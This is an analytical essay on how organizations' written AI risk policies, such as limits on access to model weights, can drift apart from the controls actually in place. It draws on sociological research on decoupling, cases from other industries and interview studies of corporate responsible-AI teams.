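# Written AI risk policies and the technical controls behind them: how the two come apart

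## What decoupling means, and when a control counts as in place

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what the organization does. The idea comes from sociology, where Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, used it to explain why schools, hospitals and government agencies keep elaborate rules that have little to do with their daily work. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish many rules on which dangerous abilities they test for, who may handle a model and when they would hold one back. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a stated risk, such as an access restriction or a required test. Outsiders can read the rules but can seldom see the controls behind them, so they often have to judge from a document whether a control exists.

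For example, an AI company might adopt a rule that only staff on a named list may read the weights of its newest model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, away from the company's filters and monitoring. The research organization RAND called them the crown jewels of an AI organization's work in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. In its newsletter, RAND listed reducing the number of people with access as one step companies could take immediately. Leading developers made a similar promise to the White House in 2023, which included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

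Whether such a rule counts as in place depends on whether "in place" means written, built, in use or working.

### One rule in four states

The control is *written* once the company has put the rule into a document, and that document is the evidence. It should give a date and the name of whoever approved it, and explain how people get onto the list and what "read" means. In a loosely worded rule, "read" could mean asking the model questions through a chat window or copying its weight files to a laptop.

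A control is *built* once a mechanism exists that can refuse someone. For weights, this usually means the storage system checks each request against the list and refuses everyone else. An outsider would want to see the live system's access settings or, better, watch an engineer who is not on the list request the files and be refused. Weights suit this kind of control. RAND noted in a later report that a company can keep weights centrally on secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rule about know-how therefore depends much more on how people behave.

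It is harder to establish whether the control is *in use*, because a company may hold copies of the weights on the training cluster, on the servers that answer customers, in backups, and in folders made for past experiments. The law firm Hogan Lovells includes wrongly configured security settings and unmonitored extra copies in its list of ways that weights can leak. Good security on one server is therefore little evidence that the other copies are secure. An examiner needs an inventory of the copies and several months of access logs for each, and can compare the logs with the list of people who were allowed access on each day. This comparison can reveal, for example, whether someone who had left the team was still reading the weights.

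The control is *working* if it has its intended effect, here keeping the weights from people without permission. Whether it does depends on who is trying to get them. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes its protections, in two risk reports from 2026, as covering non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or attackers backed by a nation-state. A control may therefore work against a curious employee and fail against an intelligence service, and the company may have said so openly. RAND recommends exercises in which an outside team imitates particular attackers, and a capable team's failure to get in is decent evidence that the control works against them. The absence of known thefts is much weaker evidence, because a company that cannot detect a theft will not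 know of any.

Controls usually, but not always, pass through these states in order. An engineer may lock the storage on her own initiative months before anyone writes a policy. A control can also return to an earlier state while the written policy stays the same, for instance when the company moves to a new cluster and nobody carries over the old settings.

### Scaffolded controls and the yes/no question

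A control that is somewhere between written and built can easily look more complete to outsiders than it is. *Scaffolded control* is a working term, not a standard one, for a control that has its policy text, owner, template or unfinished code in place but does not yet act on the system. For the weight rule, a company might have an approved policy, a head of security named as its owner, a form for requesting access, and a half-finished program that nobody has connected to the storage. These may have taken a good deal of work, but anyone in the company can still copy the weights.

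Now a large customer sends the company a questionnaire with the yes-or-no question "Do you restrict access to weights?" The compliance officer checks the policy and ticks yes. Her answer is honest, because the policy does restrict access. But the question doesn't specify whether it means a written policy or a control that has been shown to work, so a company whose locks have withstood a hired break-in team would tick the same box.

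An organization that says it has a plan may not use it. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) reports interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. When asked "Do you produce a strategy or planning document?", 93 said yes, including some whose organizations were still writing their first plan. To separate used plans from unused ones, the interviewers then asked how often the organization planned, who took part and how useful the plan was. Thirteen leaders knew too little, or would say too little, for the researchers to classify their answers. Of the remaining 80 organizations, 24 had a plan that did not affect their daily work. Some leaders could not find the document, and "doorstop" was one description of it. The classification is rough, since two researchers agreed on only 74% of the cases they both checked,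 and it relies on what leaders said about their own organizations.

Narrower wording helps. For the White House pledge, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* uses an indicator that counts only restrictions on the weights themselves, not on data or code. A company that has restricted access only to its source code would fail. The indicator still doesn't specify what counts as proof. A better one would require companies to report how many accounts read the weights in the last ninety days and how many of those were not on the approved list. A company without a working control would either be unable to produce these figures or produce figures that reveal the gap.

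The company holds nearly all such evidence internally, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the auditing of leading developers as third-party work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

### Why organizations separate rules from work

Meyer and Rowan, then at Stanford, asked why organizations have so much formal structure, such as departments, job titles and written procedures, if it does not run the work. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, that many decisions went unimplemented, and that inspection was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the prevailing theories, which drew on Max Weber and held that organizations have formal structure because it coordinates complicated work.

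Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Modern societies share beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety program and qualified professionals. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whatever the evidence about results, not because they are false. Adopting the expected parts makes an organization look responsible and helps it raise money, while leaving them out exposes it to the charge of negligence even if its work is good. Their smallest example is No Smoking signs, which building managers need for their own protection "regardless of their enforcement". Economic forecasts can also reassure a firm's investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

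Formal parts adopted for such reasons often fit the work badly. They cost money without adding to immediate output. They are also general, so a government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. And because different parts of society press different rules on the same organization, the rules may contradict each other. The weight rule would fit the work badly if a training run failed at two in the morning and the only engineer awake was not on the list.

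Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organization can respond to the conflict and thought each only a partial solution. It can refuse the rule and lose support. It can follow the rule rigidly and shut out the outside world, but then it manages its dealings with that world badly. It can admit that its structure does not match its work, which destroys the legitimacy that the structure was there to provide. Or it can promise reform, as corporate roadmaps often do, but it then concedes that its present structure is not valid.

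Decoupling avoids all four drawbacks. The formal structure stays in place for outsiders to see, while staff work in whatever way the task requires. Managers delegate tasks to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals shift from results to categories, so a hospital focuses on how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured.

Once work no longer follows the written rules, inspection becomes a threat. A thorough inspection would only make public "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency" and signal that managers do not trust their own people. So managers inspect little, or inspect only as a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials and categories at face value, because doing so is more stable than checking.

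A decoupled organization keeps working because people inside and outside it assume that everyone else is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence and good faith. Colleagues overlook anomalies, spare each other embarrassment and sort out practical problems among themselves. Meyer and Rowan wrote that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse in the long run.

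The article is a theoretical argument with six propositions and suggestions for testing them, but no data of its own. The argument is not meant to hold equally for all organizations, which the article places along a line. At one end, customers can judge the output, and organizations survive by being efficient. At the other, the output is hard to judge, and survival depends on conforming to what society expects. For example, a government can inspect a car and ban it, but cannot as easily discredit a high-school graduate. AI safeguards fall at various points on this line. An examiner with the right access can directly test the access controls on a model's weights. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe is much harder to judge, because several years without one could be due to good protection or luck.

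*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It proposes that as regulatory pressure grows, organizations add ethics committees, governance roles and audit procedures without a matching gain in control over decisions such as deployment. The hypothesis still needs to be tested, much as Meyer and Rowan's propositions did in 1977.

### Policies that nobody carries out, and policies that do not help

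Bromley and Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), thirty-five years after Meyer and Rowan, that researchers had concentrated on one kind of decoupling and overlooked another that was more common and more consequential. In *policy-practice decoupling*, the familiar kind, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, or carries it out only in part. In *means-ends decoupling*, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

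The weight rule can fail in two ways. If the company has the policy but no lock, or locks only one of its nine servers, its practice doesn't match its policy. Or the company may enforce the access list on every server and have a committee review it each quarter, but let the list grow to include almost everyone in research. The control is then fully in use but no longer does much to keep the weights from leaking, and an auditor who checked only whether the reviews took place would find nothing wrong.

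Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to become the more prevalent form as monitoring increases. Organizations face growing pressure to be transparent and to show that they do what they have promised. Under that pressure, an empty policy is no longer useful and looks like a moral failure, as Ali, Christin and colleagues put it when summarizing the argument in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). So organizations implement their policies. But monitors can check activity far more easily than effect. For example, they can count quarterly reviews but not the thefts those reviews prevented. Where results are hard to measure, an organization can therefore satisfy its monitors with a lot of visible work of unknown value. Bromley and Powell also thought this outcome was more likely when staff champion an outside cause within the organization, or when the organization faces many separate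 demands from its environment. For these reasons, Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was a good candidate for means-ends decoupling.

Means-ends decoupling consumes resources in a way that an empty policy does not. Bromley and Powell expected it to make internal structures more complex, make reform permanent, and divert resources from the organization's main goals. In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Bromley and colleagues quote, had identified the creation of new units to manage the audit as a telltale sign.

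It is less certain how far organizations have moved from one kind of gap to the other. Bromley and Powell based their conclusion on a critical review of earlier research, not on a count. The charity study seems to fit it, since planning had become part of the routine in 49 of the 80 organizations, about twice as many as had left the plan unused. But the researchers recorded only whether planning had changed the daily work, not whether it helped the people the charities serve, so their results do not show that the 49 plans were useless. Monitoring has not eliminated the older gap either. Brandtner (2021) compared what nonprofits reported in a survey about their management practices with five million words of text from their websites. Evaluation restrained them from embellishing, but mismatches between talk and practice remained frequent. Ratings also created a new kind of mismatch by leading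 organizations to play down practices they had.

### Lying, unfinished work and error

Suppose that, two years after the rule took effect, an examiner finds that anyone in the company can read the weights from one server. That finding alone does not show whether the cause is decoupling or one of three things that look like it from outside.

Decoupling can involve a lie but doesn't require one. The policy may be sincere, and the officer who ticked yes may have believed it. If an executive who knew about the open server told a regulator that only listed staff had access, that was a lie. To show this, an investigator needs evidence of what the executive knew at the time, such as a ticket that reported the open server and a record of who received it. The exact wording of the statement also matters, because the open server makes "nobody outside the list has access" false but not "our policy restricts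 access". An organization's practice can drift from its policy for years without anyone being deceived, and the lying can begin when somebody asks a direct question.

Often nobody decides to create the gap between policy and practice. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. An investigator who looks only for someone to blame will miss the unplanned gaps.

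If, however, the security team had not reached that server yet, the examiner should find a schedule that predates the visit, a budget, earlier deadlines that the team met, and a status report that lists the server as outstanding. Some companies say publicly that their controls are not yet in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, the policy in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The developer promises strong controls on its weights "if and when we observe evidence" that its models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas, which does not imply that the controls already exist. The assessors still gave the framework 0% for measurable containment targets because it had none. Without such targets, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the eventual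 controls are strong enough to keep the promise.

Decoupling can happen even when an organization intends to carry out its policy. Bromley and colleagues distinguish organizations that lack the will to carry out a plan from those that lack the capacity. The leader of an infertility support group told them that her organization spent a long time planning before it realized it could not afford to hire anyone. The decisions, she said, "were just fantasies". In the same way, an AI company that is short of security engineers can have a policy without the control it describes. The control's planned completion dates are the best evidence of whether that gap is temporary. One postponement is ordinary, but if the company has postponed the control four times while keeping the policy on its website and still answering yes on questionnaires, the gap is lasting and the company is taking credit for a control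 it does not have.

The remaining possibility is that someone entered a wrong setting by mistake while everybody believed the server was secure. The records should then point to a specific change on a specific day, or to a faulty test that passed. The discovery would surprise staff, and the company would probably close the server quickly, search for the same fault elsewhere and correct what it had told outsiders. In a decoupled organization, the discovery surprises hardly any of the staff, because they have been using the open server for months to avoid the slow official route. They go back to using it some time after the examiner leaves.

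Mistakes that last are the hardest to classify. A wrong access setting made on a server in the first month can last two years if nobody was assigned to test it, or if the person assigned filled in the form without testing it. The original mistake was innocent, but the missing inspection is what Meyer and Rowan would lead one to expect. The examiner will then learn more from the history of the checks than from the setting, especially from who was responsible for testing access to the server and when they last did so.

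## Earlier cases: share buybacks, chemical safety, environmental certificates and equal employment

For two decades after Meyer and Rowan's article, most evidence of decoupling came from close studies of single organizations. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) mentions one in which an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but kept discretion over hiring and promotion. Such a case shows that decoupling happens, but to learn how often it happens and in which organizations, researchers need to measure what many organizations did after adopting the same policy.

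### Buybacks that companies announced but did not make

In a share buyback, a company spends its cash on its own shares and so passes the money to its stockholders. The board first approves a written plan that gives the number of shares, the reason for buying them and the source of the money, and the company releases parts of the plan to the press. The plan does not specify when the company will buy, and the company may buy only a small fraction of the shares or none.

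In the 1980s, large investors wanted proof that managers were working for shareholders and not spending spare cash on acquisitions and perks. Many companies responded by adopting plans to buy back their own shares. The 412 large and medium-sized American companies in Westphal and Zajac's sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year that a plan was open, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares they could have bought under it. Under earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

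Companies bought back fewer of the shares they had announced when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power with an index of four signs: the chief executive had served longer than the directors, had arrived before most of them, and also chaired the board, and the directors owned little stock. A company was less likely to complete its buyback if its directors sat on the boards of other firms that had announced buybacks without carrying them out. Companies that had adopted an executive pay plan and never used it also later bought fewer of the shares they had announced. Most of these links were stronger where the chief executive was powerful.

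The effects are statistically reliable but small. With cash flow, debt, size, past performance and other factors held constant, a company one standard deviation higher on the power index bought about 0.4 percentage points less per year, compared with an average of 9. A company whose directors' other firms had all bought nothing would buy about 2 points less than one whose directors' other firms had bought everything. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that unfinished plans were common than that powerful chief executives explain most of them.

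Companies may also have innocent reasons for leaving a plan unfinished, such as a lawsuit, a price war or a new research project that needs the money. Westphal and Zajac replied that such surprises should affect companies with strong and weak chief executives alike, and so could not produce the pattern they found. That seems right, but it does not rule out a lasting difference between the two groups that the researchers did not measure.

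Investors did little to discourage the gap between policy and practice. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), an earlier study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that stock prices could rise when a company adopted a long-term incentive plan for its chief executive, even if the company never put the plan into effect. Companies had granted no shares at all under 54% of such plans. Adopting a plan also deterred reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) concluded that early adopters were more likely to want the plan for its stated purpose, while later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy it had come to carry.

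According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed. Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors reacted less favorably to the announcements as unfulfilled plans accumulated. Companies with more institutional shareholders, the investors who had asked for accountability, tended to carry out less of their plans, although this link weakened in the fuller versions of the model.

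### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's emissions

A buyback plan specifies a number of shares, so anyone with the trading data can see how much of it the company carried out. Safety and environmental pledges seldom include such a number. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied one of the best-known of these pledges, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, created the program in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

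Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and as King and Lenox pointed out, a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each year, members assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the reports. This is self-attestation, an organization's own statement, without an outside check, that it meets a requirement. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

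King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of member firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 by 1996, and because these firms were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

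Because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by the inverse of the amount whose accidental release triggers an emergency report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated, for each year and each branch of the industry, what a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's relative emissions score was the standardized difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, so a positive score meant that it emitted more than normal for its size and branch.

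Members were dirtier than comparable firms in 1990 and then improved more slowly. On the relative score, they fell behind non-members by 0.045 per year, compared with a typical spread in yearly change of about 0.4. The same comparison of individual facilities gave a difference of 0.021. Both differences were statistically significant.

A stricter test compared each firm's record before and after it joined or left the program, and found no significant effect in either direction. Few firms joined or left in those years, so the test relied on little data. King and Lenox therefore concluded only tentatively that the program slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it did not speed it up.

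Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But the acceleration after 1990 came mainly from firms outside the program, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to companies that had not signed up.

The findings have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and their slower progress could reflect diminishing returns. The main firm-level model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in yearly improvement. The researchers also did not measure worker accidents or the safety of transport and suppliers, which the codes covered.

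King and Lenox observed emissions but not daily compliance, so they could not tell which kind of decoupling they had found. Some members may have signed the codes and done nothing (policy-practice decoupling). Others may have carried out every listed practice without emitting less, because the codes required practices but did not limit emissions (means-ends decoupling).

### Certificates and daily routine

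To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, companies pay an independent auditor to confirm that they have a policy, procedures, training, records and internal reviews, instead of attesting to this themselves. But like the Responsible Care codes, the standard covers how a company manages its environmental effects and does not set emission limits.

Boiral (2007) studied nine organizations certified to the same standard. They had adapted the standard to their own aims and constraints, and what managers said about the system differed from how people behaved under it. Managers credited the system with efficiency and formal rationality, which Boiral called myths in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The cases show that a company can pass an audit without making the procedures part of its ordinary work, but nine cases are too few to establish how common this is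 among certified organizations.

Data on the environmental performance of facilities suggest that it matters how well a facility implements the standard. Certified facilities as a group did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Only those that implemented the standard well did, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which ones they are.

### How compliance structures became proof of compliance

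In the cases so far, anyone who looked up the trades or the emissions could see the gap. In American employment law, such a gap can disappear from official view because the people who judge compliance begin to accept the formal structure as what the law requires. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*. "Endogenous" means arising from within, and here the organizations a law regulates help decide what it means.

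The process starts with a vague law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but did not specify in detail what employers must do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with measures that look like fair treatment, such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and antiharassment policies. Other employers copied them. Once most respectable employers have these structures, they look like the natural way to obey the law, and employers point to them when an employee sues. Judges then begin to treat them as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. Each such ruling gives other employers another reason to adopt the structures, whether or not they change who gets promoted.

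Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found that grievance procedures for employees without a union increased exponentially between 1964 and 1983. In another survey she cites, about a third of companies with 100 or more employees had such a procedure in 1984, up from 10–15% five years earlier.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They examined whether judges deferred to an employer's formal structures by treating the mere presence of those structures as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the employee bringing the case had little power, and when the legal theory required a ruling on something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's intent.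 This fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that people rely on formal structure where they cannot easily judge the substance.

Suppose a warehouse worker claims that her manager passed her over because of her race, and the employer produces an equal opportunity policy and a complaints procedure. A judge could ask how many complaints the procedure has upheld, who decides them, and whether employees who complain keep their jobs. A judge who defers to the policy and procedure without asking these questions has in effect established only that they exist, not whether the manager discriminated.

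*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analyzed the same opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures uncritically. Employers with good procedures may discriminate less, and so deserve to win more often, and a well-run grievance procedure is relevant evidence. But the judges in question did not scrutinize the structures in any meaningful way, so they could not tell a well-run procedure from an empty one. The opinions also leave out cases that settled early, and although they show how judges reasoned, they can't be used to estimate how many employers discriminated despite having a good procedure in place.

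### When practice catches up

Other researchers have followed organizations long enough to see *recoupling*, in which practice comes into line with a policy that was at first only formal. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) traces this process in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had formally adopted a rule-based method of allocating its budget, but managers from the old system kept allocating money by their own judgment. To keep up the appearance of following the method, managers hired staff who understood it. The new staff believed in the method, and as they gained numbers and influence, they made the agency use it.

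Schools can also recouple. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) draws on two years of observation at an urban elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms as they liked, whatever the official accountability policy. When a new principal enforced the policy, teachers who had been confident in their work no longer knew what counted as doing it well, and the school went through a long period of conflict. Meyer and Rowan had argued that decoupling protects an organization from this kind of disruption. Hallett's account supports that argument but also shows that the protection can end. Whether the enforced policy helped the pupils is a separate question.

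Neither case fits the account in which leaders adopt an empty policy and everyone then gets used to it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen conducted interviews at 17 multinational corporations and linked different gaps between policy and practice to different pressures. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm about what it was doing, managers tended to fake compliance deliberately, according to how they saw their own interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the firm muddled through, and the outcome depended on how far its managers agreed about the situation. More disclosure might help with the first problem, but it would do little for a firm whose managers cannot agree on what to do.

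Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, went further and defended some of the gap between what companies say and do about corporate social responsibility (CSR). They argued that companies which announce ideals they do not yet meet are not necessarily hypocrites, because the announcement can help bring the practice about. Employees can quote it to their managers, and critics can quote it to the company. Companies that could speak only of what they had already achieved would say less and might attempt less. The article is theoretical, so it cannot show how often talk has this effect. The argument also depends on somebody taking the words seriously enough to complain. In the buyback data, investors were well placed to complain but apparently rewarded the announcement anyway.

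Responsible Care is a partial test of the idea, because the program changed after the period King and Lenox studied. When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, an industry representative named Yosie replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that the program now included a mandatory security program "with third-party verification". He also cited recognition from that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. Yosie described new rules, not lower emissions, but the rules did address the weakness King and Lenox identified. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, the study had directly helped the program "achieve its promise". On this account, the pledge eventually led to firmer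 rules, after outsiders measured its effects and published an unflattering result.

### The conditions under which organizations keep pledges

Research on American air pollution offers the closest look at what separates kept pledges from broken ones. The Environmental Protection Agency ran a program in which facilities committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) summarized an early version of the research on it by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short. On average, facilities that made the commitment went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the researchers found evidence of this improvement only among facilities with clean compliance records, not among those with poor ones.

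The published article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), used data on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to examine how regulators influenced whether facilities followed through on commitments to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Poor past compliance again predicted poor follow-through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on an organization's own wish to do right, but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

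The early research also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves. This is a natural reward for cooperation, and it may do no harm at a plant with a good record. But a plant without one has so far offered only a promise, and less inspection makes the plant less likely to keep it.

The finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's view that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions, because the threats come at different times. A company that signs under threat may want mainly to make the threat go away, and signing achieves that. King and Lenox meant penalties for members that sign and then do not perform. Their model was the American nuclear power industry, whose own institute inspects plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King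 and Lenox based their hypothesis on a comparison of two industries, and the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

Pressure to comply can come from customers and nongovernmental organizations as well as governments. Christmann and Taylor (2005) found in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected. The firms' own capabilities also mattered. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King lists pressure from nongovernmental organizations and the threat of regulation as ways to discipline a program's members. He also lists impartial compliance checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules as the program grows.

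Conditions inside the organization are harder for outsiders to change. The buyback study suggests that it helps to have a board that can insist on the policy against the chief executive's interests. Tilcsik's agency suggests that it also helps to have staff who believe in the policy and have enough influence to act on it. Neither case shows that outsiders can create these conditions by asking for them. A company can appoint a committee or hire a specialist for show, as it did when it adopted the policy.

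All the external conditions depend on information. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law required chemical plants to publish their emissions whether or not they had joined the program, and the records began before the program did. They wrote that an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries.

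## Responsible-AI teams inside technology companies

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's pledge against a public register. No such register records what happens when a technology company's employee warns that a product could harm people, so researchers have mostly had to ask the employees. From about 2018, many large technology companies published principles on fairness, transparency and accountability in AI and hired staff to apply them. Their work goes by names such as responsible AI, AI ethics, or trust and safety. They test whether a system serves some groups worse than others, look for ways people could misuse it, and recommend changes to the product teams that build and release it.

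Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people for their 2023 study, most of them current or former ethics staff at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning outside responsible AI. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who agreed may not be typical, so the interviews are better evidence of how ethics work gets blocked than of how often that happens. The names below are pseudonyms.

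Most interviewees found product teams friendly. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said people were happy to help. But the ethics staff lacked authority. Senior leaders had created the ethics teams, but had seldom given them a budget for new data or the power to require a change before a launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

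### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

Product managers decide how a team spends its time before a launch. A fairness evaluation can take weeks, and if it finds problems in the training data, someone has to pay for new data or relabel the old. Sam, who had left a large company for a nonprofit, said that nobody at the company opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time and had to get to launch. Ethics staff had their best experiences when teams consulted them while designing the product, but teams often came to them after training the model, when any serious change would cause a delay.

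The second obstacle was measurement. Companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and the most important, called "North Star" metrics, guide work across the company. Ethics staff had no comparable number. When one of them recommended software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor the research set a threshold. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He could not recall seeing evidence that concrete while there, and without it the company kept favoring engagement.

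Companies also reorganized their teams often, believing they could improve their structure through constant small experiments, as they do with their products. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganizations were especially damaging to ethics work because the staff relied on personal relationships instead of formal authority. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation, and a reorganization could make that knowledge useless.

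Siva, a director at a large company who did not work on ethics, told Ali and colleagues that he had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said a small team could not audit every product, and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. This is a reasonable defense, since a company can place its controls inside product teams. But Siva also said that he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch, and that in a well-managed company "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

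The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how many product managers know about these teams, but the replies matter because product managers are the people ethics staff most need to persuade.

### Why the risk falls on individuals

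When a company requires a security review, the reviewer who finds a flaw is doing an assigned job. Most of the ethics staff in the 2023 study had no comparable required review, so raising a problem was a personal decision. A person who objected might delay a launch that colleagues' promotions depended on, and could not prove that the harm would have occurred. Sam said that arguing loudly for slowing down was risky because it "was not built into the process".

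Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem around a launch. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower, and he realized that "there were really no protections in place". He also thought people in his position were often too junior to decide whether to stop a product.

Some people faced more risk than others. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, observed that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalized groups and had experienced discrimination. This made them more likely to speak up, in workplaces where some engineers thought it acceptable to tear a colleague down. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines, as a warning.

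### How ethics staff gain and lose influence

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) looked more closely at whether this work changes products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 American professionals at eight companies, half of them at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Five were contractors or volunteers. Most of the interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem does not get in a product team's way, but fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a release. One team had added a fairness metric to the platform its company uses to compare versions of a product. An engineer there said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate matter from including it.

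Legal risk was the most reliable argument for getting product teams to act. One interviewee explained that if a company lawyer said a regulation required a change, this overrode any disagreement among executives. Some companies had set up whole teams to document models or reduce unfairness in ad delivery because existing or expected laws required it. Ethics staff also presented their concerns as matters of product quality, since a chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a bad product regardless of anyone's views on ethics. In the earlier study, Kate had very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and had instead offered to help them make something better.

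The third opening came in a crisis, when bad publicity or an approaching election led companies to give ethics staff more freedom to change models. Some of those changes lasted. An engineer at a social media company built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and it led to a broader project on sensitive content. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product, which produces new text or images. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as a selling point, but it accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Ethics staff changed products in these cases, but the study relies on their own accounts and does not measure how much harm the changes prevented.

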